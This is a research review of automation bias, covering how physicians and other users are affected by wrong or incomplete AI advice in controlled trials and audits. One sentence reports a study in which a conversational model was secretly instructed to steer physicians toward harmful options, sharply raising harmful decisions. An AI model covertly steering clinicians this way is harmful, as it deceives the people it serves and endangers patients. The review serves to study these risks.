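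Participants were less confident after seeing the conflicting estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it, possibly because the disagreement remained unresolved for them. This drop in confidence suggests that the AI influenced even people who kept their original prediction. Weight of advice does not capture that influence, because it is 0 for anyone whose prediction stays the same.

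As Salvador notes, the experiment had no group without advice. Confidence might have fallen somewhat even without advice when people considered the same question a second time. The finding also doesn't show whether their final predictions were worse.

An earlier experiment did include a group without advice, and its result appears to be the opposite. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, 458 people classified images, some of them with AI advice. The advice could increase overconfidence, and showing how certain the AI was reduced this effect. The two results are compatible if advice makes people more confident when it matches their own judgment and less confident when it doesn't, because in the money-sharing game it never did.

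Participants in the money-sharing game followed the advice selectively. Among those whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident. Deferring can be sensible when people have reason to doubt their own answer, but it becomes dangerous if the advice is wrong and they have no independent fact to test it against. Participants in this game had no such fact, only their impression of a short conversation.

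### Which explanation fits which situation

People are most likely to skip checks when the contrary evidence takes work to obtain. In Manzey's first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped the most of these extra steps. Competing tasks probably have a similar effect, which would explain many of the errors students made while steering in Skitka's simulator.

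Trained people doing routine checks are more likely to look at evidence without taking it in, because they know which readings to open and expect them to be normal. Hospitals that use computer logs to supervise staff should remember that a log can show that a physician opened a negative pregnancy test before treating an ectopic pregnancy, but not whether she registered the result.

People rarely seem to deliberately discount a fact that contradicts the AI when the fact is clear and they know how reliable it is. For example, a physician who treats an ectopic pregnancy despite the negative pregnancy test has more likely overlooked or skimmed the result than read it and decided to trust the AI instead. Discounting is more plausible when the evidence against the AI is the person's own judgment, such as a radiologist's impression that a faint line on an X-ray is a fracture. Her impression has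 no stated reliability, and the AI's disagreement is a reason to doubt it.

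## Physicians given wrong suggestions in controlled trials

Physicians can check an AI's advice against both their medical knowledge and the facts of the case. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether this ability protects physicians from wrong advice when they have also learned how AI systems fail.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

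The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written cases, usually fictitious). They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT.

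The researchers left ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered for 22 of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other 22. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but that matters little here because the researchers chose the errors. In their follow-up trial of nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they inserted errors into advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

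*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), an essay by a physician, describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but the physicians had never received one.

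A physician who accepted ALS made a commission error, because the antibodies and the symptoms both pointed to myasthenia gravis. The invented electromyogram could also mislead her, because she had to notice that the case didn't include one, which is harder than comparing two numbers on a screen. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the planned errors as subtle but recognisable to trained doctors.

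### What the 14-point difference means

Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. These averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 points.

The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each, one group might by chance include more experienced people. The adjustment widened the gap because, in effect, the physicians given flawed advice would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others, according to the model, if everyone had received the same advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points and includes the raw gap, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

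Both figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases would be about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. It would be smaller if some of the loss came from the error-free cases, since a physician who caught one error might have rejected good advice in the next case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the loss across the whole group.

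The scoring also affects the result. According to MedPath, physicians earned up to 18 points for the diagnosis they considered most likely and at most 1 point for each supporting finding, opposing finding or next step. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only 2 points for the most likely diagnosis. On that diagnosis, physicians given flawed advice scored 76.1% and the others 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. Since total scores differed by 14.0 percentage points, the groups must have differed less on the remaining items, and the earlier weights would probably have produced a smaller gap. The heavier weight is defensible because physicians treat patients for the diagnosis they settle on.

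A harder problem is that nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the 14-point difference may combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Only the harm is clear evidence of automation bias. Suppose that 6 out of 10 physicians would recognise myasthenia gravis unaided, 9 would with correct advice, and 5 would with wrong advice. The two advised groups would differ by 4 physicians, but wrong advice would have turned only 1 right answer into a wrong one. The other 3 physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway and did not get the help that the control group got.

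Results from other trials cannot fill this gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested AI access among 60 physicians who had also received training, but comparing scores between trials loses the protection of random assignment. How much the 20-hour course helped is also unclear because, as Bihorac points out, everyone had taken it.

### Whether the machine was responsible

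In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician might have abandoned the diagnosis of myasthenia gravis just as readily if a colleague had suggested ALS and mentioned an electromyogram. If so, the trial would show that bad advice is harmful, but not whether it matters that the advice came from a machine.

Both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, so the trial varied the accuracy of the advice but not its source. It lacked a control group that received the same flawed text attributed to a human consultant. A complete design would have four groups, with right and wrong advice under both an AI label and a human label. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under the AI label and by 5 under the human label, the 9-point difference would be the effect of believing that a machine had written the advice.

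In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as human or AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

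The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them. This is consistent with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence on automation bias because adopting advice is an error only when the advice is wrong.

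The objection therefore holds up well for labels. But these experiments keep the wording constant, and a language model may influence physicians partly through its wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than its content deserves, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. A test would need real errors made by language models and by physicians on the same cases. These errors may differ in kind, because language models sometimes invent test results, while physicians who cite a result have usually seen it.

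The objection mainly weakens the claim that physicians trust machines more than they trust people, for which these trials offer little support. It matters less to the claim that physicians show automation bias, because a physician can show it even if she would have believed a colleague just as easily.

What a hospital can do about a wrong suggestion depends on whether it came from a physician or an AI system, though the source makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about this line of research, notes that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, while designers can change an AI system and its interface.

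### Radiologists and pathologists

A wrong suggestion may be harder to resist when the only evidence against it is an image that the physician has to interpret. A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues became a standard reference for this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the usual scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

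| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are much larger than the one in Lahore. But there were no unaided readings for comparison, so these drops, like the one in Lahore, reflect both the harm of wrong suggestions and the benefit of right ones.

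The drop was smaller among very experienced physicians (37 points) than among inexperienced ones (about 60 points). This difference may reflect greater knowledge more than greater independence from the suggestions, because novices would reach fewer correct answers on their own.

In Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-cell study, 28 participants judged the same 20 images, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly all were pathologists, and most had more than 15 years of experience. In each session, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

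Unlike the errors in the other two experiments, this AI's errors were its own. It was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and the researchers also applied it to images from two other collections, one of which contained bowel cancer images. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the images and contained substantial errors on the rest.

A sample above the study's 25% threshold contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may receive the wrong treatment.

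The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one.

The AI seems not to have helped with the question that determines whether to run the genetic test, and perhaps did a little harm, although a difference of 38 to 29 could easily be chance. The two results are compatible because an estimate can become more accurate without crossing the threshold. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar mix of better accuracy and misplaced reliance for language models.

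Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, as there were 19 among 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. However, the switches made under time pressure had larger errors, averaging 27.8 points from the true value compared with 19.4 points for the others.

There are too few cases to be confident in either finding. The equal counts are also compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. The errors varied so much in size that a gap of 8.4 points between two sets of 19 could easily be due to chance, and Rosbach and colleagues present it only as a description of their data.

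The full set of estimates gives better evidence that time pressure makes the errors worse. On the researchers' scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. People who move further towards the AI's figure when rushed will also move further in the wrong direction when that figure is wrong. However, a countdown does not fully reproduce the conditions of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and a pathologist can still choose to spend longer on a difficult one.

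More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as in the mammography results. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up the study's four levels of experience. Reliance was higher when participants felt more confident in an estimate made with the AI's help, so a pathologist's confidence in a result is poor evidence that she reached it independently.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

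In each of these experiments, the evidence against the AI was present in a single case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied evidence that builds up over many patients. In two online experiments, a total of 223 physicians treated fictitious patients for an invented disease with a drug still under development.

Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were in fact unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

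At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
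| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, compared with about 3 of the others. The drug worked equally well for everyone, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician among the "low sensitivity" patients.

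The physicians had seen enough patients to doubt the AI's labels. On average, they treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 12 would have recovered, and about 27 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom about 19 would have recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups. But because the physicians followed the AI, they treated more "high sensitivity" patients and would have seen more of them recover. A physician who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would conclude that the drug worked better in that group, as the label indicated.

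The correlations fit this explanation. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for them (r = 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). But physicians could also have used the drug more because they had come to believe it worked.

The AI probably did not cause all of the overrating. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Many physicians may have rated the useless drug so highly because they reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That does not explain the lower ratings for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often.

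In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability made no clear difference to whom they treated. It is also unclear whether the AI label mattered. In the team's earlier experiments, published in 2025, internet users relied on the same kind of false classification, though the researchers had not explicitly presented it as the work of an AI. This gives no sign that people defer especially to machines, but the participants also differed, so it is not the controlled comparison needed to settle the dispute over the Lahore trial.

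The physicians had some reason to trust the classification. Medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and they knew nothing about this disease. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. A physician who assumed that it drew on thousands of earlier patients could reasonably give little weight to the 60 in front of her. Vinas and colleagues accept that this might explain the treatment decisions, but argue that the final ratings should have reflected the recoveries the physicians had just watched. Their argument is strongest for the experiment with the useless drug, where physicians left an average of about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered anyway.

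### From written cases to patients

Researchers plant errors because waiting for real ones is impractical. The 44 physicians in Lahore worked on a total of 264 cases. If the AI had been wrong in 1% of them, the trial would have contained two or three errors, too few to measure their effect. Planting errors and randomly assigning who sees them gives good evidence that wrong advice can change a physician's decision, even after training and when consulting the AI is optional.

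These trials are much weaker evidence of how often wrong suggestions mislead physicians in practice. In the Lahore trial, the group given flawed advice received an error in half of its cases. If each error lowers a case's score by 23 points, an AI that is wrong in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by only about one point, or by more if physicians checked it less carefully. None of these trials tested this by varying the error rate.

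A fixed mistake in a written recommendation is easier to resist than an AI that steers physicians towards a wrong answer in conversation. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer physicians towards harmful options, and the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%.

A vignette also supplies the facts in advance. The physician with the myasthenia gravis case already had the antibody result. In a clinic she would have had to order the test, and an early suggestion of ALS might have led her to order a different one. Written cases could therefore understate the harm from wrong suggestions. They could also overstate it, because in practice a patient can return, a colleague can object, and a later test can correct the diagnosis.

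*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials have used written cases or structured tasks. The study used simulated consultations, which are closer to practice. Physicians received suggestions from a voice-based AI while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and the study still found a sign of over-reliance.

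In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, even in a realistic trial, a physician might reject the suggested diagnosis but order a helpful test because of it, and a count of accepted diagnoses would miss that influence.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign of wholesale copying. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could tell the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes could also be similar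 because the physicians and the chatbot usually agreed, and a few copied mistakes would not show up in a comparison of so many notes. Finding them would require identifying the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong and checking what the physicians did next.

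## Experiments in which the AI leaves out options

When an AI leaves out an option, a physician has no suggestion to check against the facts of the case. Researchers have studied such omissions far less than wrong suggestions. In the Lahore trial, physicians were randomly assigned to receive wrong advice. Hardly anyone has run the equivalent experiment for omissions, in which some people get a list containing the right answer and others get the same list without it. The evidence comes mostly from audits of what AI systems leave out and from a handful of experiments that address the question indirectly.

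### How a shortlist can narrow the search

When a young woman has sudden pain in her lower abdomen and the AI assistant lists appendicitis, kidney stone and urinary infection, the physician compares those three conditions instead of asking what could cause the pain. This is an easier task, and the physician can do it carefully without ever thinking of ovarian torsion, which is not on the list.

Economists call the options a person actually considers her "consideration set", which is often smaller than the full set available to her. *Choice via AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models an AI adviser that may ignore some options on a menu because it interprets the menu differently from the person asking. Someone who trusts such an adviser overlooks the same options, even if it recommends the best of those it considered.

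A list of possible explanations can also lead a physician to stop searching too early. If the list has three, she may feel that she has been thorough after testing all three, whereas without a list she would have no obvious point at which to stop.

When an AI leaves out an option, nothing on the screen shows the user that it is missing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) makes the same point about renters who ask an AI for apartments. If the AI leaves out a cheaper apartment, its recommendations still look fine, and the renter pays the difference every month. Analysts face a similar problem when an AI agent reports one analysis of their data and none of the alternatives.

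All this makes it plausible that a list narrows the options people consider, but a list could just as well remind a tired physician of torsion. The effect depends on how often the list omits the right option and on what people do when it does.

### How much AI systems leave out

To count what an AI leaves out, an auditor needs a complete list of what it could have named. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) compiled a list of all 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali. Over seven days, Pitenin repeatedly sent 96 requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. In one request, a remote worker asked for a quiet café with good wifi. In 2,208 answers, the four assistants never recommended 4,087 of the venues, or 85.6%.

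This percentage alone doesn't show a fault, because the average answer contained between four and five recommendations and had to leave out most of a large market. The requests also covered only eight kinds of customer, so a venue that suited none of them was unlikely to be recommended. But the assistants made 9,791 recommendations, enough to name every venue twice, and named only 689 venues. Even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were never recommended.

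Venues with their own website had about 1.9 times the odds of being recommended, after adjustment for other factors. Venues with more reviews, a listed price or more mentions on the web also had better odds. Quality doesn't seem to explain which venues the assistants recommended, since the average star rating made no detectable difference. Better-rated venues were, however, more likely to come first in an answer.

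These are correlations, and Norly, which funded and ran the audit, has a commercial interest in the subject, though it published its plan before collecting the main data. If the pattern is real, the assistants leave out poorly documented options, which may include some of the best. Similarly, a medical AI that learns from patient records could leave out a disease that physicians seldom recognise, because it would have few examples to learn from.

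A second answer, from the same assistant or a different one, would bring up some new options. When Pitenin repeated a request word for word, the same assistant often named different venues, and the four assistants' most frequent suggestions overlapped only partly. But over a week, all four assistants together still left out six out of seven venues.

Lo's audit makes it easier to tell whether the missing options were better, because apartments have prices. Lo invented 150 renters in New York City and gave three AI models 120 real listings for each renter, along with the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commute. The models broke one of these limits in only 1.8% of recommendations. But for 39% of the apartments they recommended, the same set of listings contained another that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. For the two OpenAI models, the better listing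 was typically $900 a month cheaper.

Some of these omissions may have been sensible, since Lo's comparison ignores floor area and a cheaper apartment can be worse in other ways. The 39% figure also varied with the mix of listings Lo used, from 18% to 51%.

The models missed the cheapest suitable listing more often when they had more listings to search. They included it in 93.7% of answers when there were ten suitable listings and in 53.5% when there were eighty. Five random picks would include it 50% of the time with ten listings and 6% of the time with eighty, so the models still did much better than chance. But a renter can easily read ten listings herself, so she needs help when there are eighty, which is when the AI is most likely to leave out the one she wants.

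### Omissions in AI diagnosis lists

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 29 written medical cases, presented in stages. At one stage, the models had to select every condition worth considering (the differential diagnosis). Many models failed more than 80% of these questions. This is the best-known recent figure for medicine, but it overstates the problem.

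However, a model failed if it left out even one right option or included a wrong one. The failure rate therefore combines omissions with additions, and it doesn't show how many lists lacked the patient's actual disease. Across all types of question, the models' average accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

Rao and colleagues also limited the models by switching off web search and leaving optional reasoning settings disabled. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are no longer current. The researchers conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early. That may be right, since the same models did much better at naming the final diagnosis, but a score that falls as much for extra options as for missing ones is weak evidence for it.

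A more useful measure is how often the final diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, a 2025 test, it appeared in 48% of difficult cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 64% for GPT-4. Both models are now old. DeepSeek-R1 missed more diagnoses even though its lists were longer, averaging about 12 conditions to GPT-4's 9, so a physician can't assume that a long list is complete.

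Omissions also occur in ordinary cases. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, 15% of the AI's outputs only partially considered alternative diagnoses. For a child with a month of runny nose and snoring, the AI concentrated on sinusitis and didn't mention enlarged adenoids. Another 1.6% of outputs had major gaps. In one, the AI didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen.

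### Mammogram prompts that miss a cancer

The earliest close test of whether users miss what an AI system leaves out comes from breast cancer screening. Specialists, known as readers, examine mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancerous so that readers don't overlook them, but it sometimes fails to mark a cancer.

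An unmarked cancer is visible on the image, like a gauge in the red, but recognising it takes judgment, as does thinking of a missing diagnosis.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, draw on their own studies of this software. Earlier research had found that it helped readers on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues looked at individual readers and cases and found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased errors elsewhere.

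They suggest three ways a reader who uses the software can miss a cancer. She may stop searching before she has examined the whole image. She may decide to recall a woman because of a suspicious area, then change her mind because the software hasn't marked it. The instructions forbade this, because the designers never meant the lack of a mark to count as evidence that an area was healthy. Or she may be less cautious from the start and rely on the software to decide about a borderline area, when she would have recalled the woman if working alone.

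Only the incomplete search is narrowing in the strict sense. In the other two cases, the reader sees the cancer but dismisses it because it isn't marked. Similarly, a physician might think of torsion but decide it's unlikely because it isn't on the assistant's list of diagnoses. Asking her to write down her own diagnoses before she sees the list would make her less likely to overlook torsion, but wouldn't stop her from dismissing it when she finds it isn't there.

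The software can worsen the performance even of readers who don't trust it. Making it more sensitive usually makes it mark more healthy areas too, and readers spend time working out why each mark is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. A long list of unlikely diagnoses might use up a physician's attention in the same way.

Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency cannot explain the errors they found, because even readers who said they mistrusted the software made them. If so, warning people not to trust the AI would solve only part of the problem. The three explanations are conjectures, though, and researchers can't tell from a reader's final decision which of them applied.

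### A diagnosis list without the right diagnosis

A small trial in Japan comes closest to testing a case like the missing torsion, where the AI leaves out a diagnosis. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 written cases from real patients. The physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half of them also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses.

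The researchers chose eight cases in which the AI's list contained the right diagnosis and eight in which it didn't. They counted an answer as correct if the physician's three diagnoses included the right one.

| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Both differences are in the expected directions, but neither is statistically significant. In the cases with an incomplete list, physicians gave 27 correct answers out of 88 with the list and 34 out of 88 without it. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the list could be anywhere from 22 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The range would be wider if the calculation accounted for each physician answering several cases.

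Only a comparison within a row shows the effect of the list. Physicians without the list also did much worse on the second set of cases, so the diagnoses that the AI missed were harder for everyone. Comparing the two rows would mix that difficulty with the effect of the list.

A second analysis of the same trial shows more clearly how the list may have done harm. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada and colleagues measured the share of physicians' diagnoses that also appeared on the AI's list. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, this share was 56.1% among physicians who saw the list and 39.9% among those who didn't, a highly significant difference.

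Both groups wrote down about the same number of diagnoses in these cases, 244 with the list and 248 without it. But the physicians with the list wrote only 107 diagnoses that weren't on it, 28% fewer than the 149 in the other group. Only these diagnoses could be correct, because everything on the list was wrong. About one in four of them was correct in each group, so the physicians' own ideas were about as good with the list as without it.

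This is the best available evidence that an incomplete list narrows the search, though the trial's format contributed to the effect. Physicians could give only three answers, so each diagnosis they took from the list displaced one of their own, whereas in a hospital they could investigate a fourth.

Across all 16 cases, the list most affected the physicians' third choices. The share of third choices that matched the list was 18.6 percentage points higher among physicians who saw the list, compared with 10.2 points for first choices. A physician might use her third choice for a condition she thinks is unlikely but dangerous, such as torsion.

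It may also matter whether people think of their own diagnoses before reading the AI's list. Most of the experienced physicians said they had done so, while most of the interns had read the list straight away. Among interns, 79.3% of diagnoses matched the list when they could see it and 52.5% when they couldn't. Among fully trained physicians, the figures were 63.7% and 56.4%. But only five interns took part, and they may have relied more on the AI because they knew less medicine.

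Even when the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians left it out of their answers 15.9% of the time. The original paper calls this an omission error.

### When lists widen the search

Newer trials usually test AI suggestions whether or not they include the right diagnosis, and report the average effect. That effect can be clearly positive. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. The study of African primary care found that 94% of the AI's outputs added something to the clinician's diagnostic thinking. For example, a clinician had diagnosed only a cold in a 25-year-old woman, and the AI flagged signs of anaemia in her blood test.

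An AI's list of diagnoses can widen physicians' search on average and still narrow it in particular cases. If the differences in Harada's trial were exact, a list would raise accuracy by about 11 points when it included the right diagnosis and lower it by about 8 points when it didn't. Physicians would then benefit overall if the list included the right diagnosis in more than about four cases in ten, and many AI systems do better than that. Patients whose disease was missing from the list would still be worse off.

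*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, a study of hospital records, did not confirm even this limited harm. It examined patients whose physicians had used an AI that takes a medical history and suggests ten diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in only half of the cases. Diagnostic errors were twice as common when the list included it as when it didn't, although that difference could be due to chance.

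One possible reason is that these physicians could examine their patients and order tests, so they had other ways to discover a disease the AI hadn't suggested. But the lists weren't randomly assigned, so the cases with a complete list may have differed in ways that made errors more likely.

Agreement between physicians and AI in everyday use is even harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, cites data from 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The lists may have been good, or clinicians may have stopped looking beyond them. In Harada's trial, even physicians who had never seen the AI's list gave diagnoses that matched it more than half the time.

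### One recommendation, several options or a list to avoid

An incomplete list may narrow physicians' search for options. Showing several options instead of one, or telling physicians only what not to do, might help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats for decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To keep the patient's blood circulating, physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

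In late 2025, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each chose treatments for four to six difficult cases written up from real patients' records. For each case, they picked one of 14 to 16 treatments from a grid with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

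The AI found 100 similar patients in past records and estimated the risk of death under each treatment. One group of physicians saw only the lowest-risk treatment, another saw two or three low-risk treatments, and a third saw up to three high-risk treatments to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
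|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation worked best, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to leave more room for physicians' own reasoning. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw a list of options to avoid. No format differed significantly from working unaided, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of this advice helped or harmed. The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% came closest to significance (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons).

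As the last column shows, the recommended treatment was usually not the best one, so physicians could do well only by finding a treatment that the AI had left out.

Many of them did so by changing the recommendation slightly. Suppose the AI recommends stopping both fluids and vasopressors, when stopping fluids and giving one vasopressor would be better. A physician who accepts the advice on fluids but overrules the advice on vasopressors ends up on a neighbouring square of the grid. Physicians often followed the AI on fluids while adjusting the vasopressors.

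Physicians given a poor recommendation chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When the recommendation was good, they did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% unaided. The increase with poor recommendations isn't significant alone, but the difference between the effects of good and poor recommendations is. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

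The experts' grid included conditional plans, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. The AI could not suggest such plans because its model contained only unconditional treatments. Yet in one case, seeing the AI's single recommendation led physicians to choose a conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did.

A likely explanation is that disagreeing with a recommendation made the physicians think again. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had led them to think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if someone were watching over the decision. Seven comments are limited evidence, but *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, also found that conflicting recommendations often prompted people to reconsider a first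 judgment. A plain summary of the patient's information may not have prompted the physicians to reconsider in the same way.

Choosing a neighbouring treatment helped here because the best treatment was often close to the AI's poor recommendation. If the AI had been further off, the same tendency to compromise would have led physicians away from the right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues used only six cases and added this analysis after collecting the data, so other cases could produce a different result.

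Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often, in 26.8% of decisions compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

The list of options to consider came closer to narrowing physicians' choices as a shortlist would be expected to. Physicians chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. They were no better at resisting poor lists than good ones, and they showed no sign of moving to better treatments nearby. Some were frustrated when opposing options were listed with similar confidence. Still, their overall results almost matched those of unaided physicians, so the narrower choice did no measurable harm.

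A list of treatments to avoid explicitly rules out options. When such a list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians. The list also suggested no alternatives, and 23 of the physicians commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

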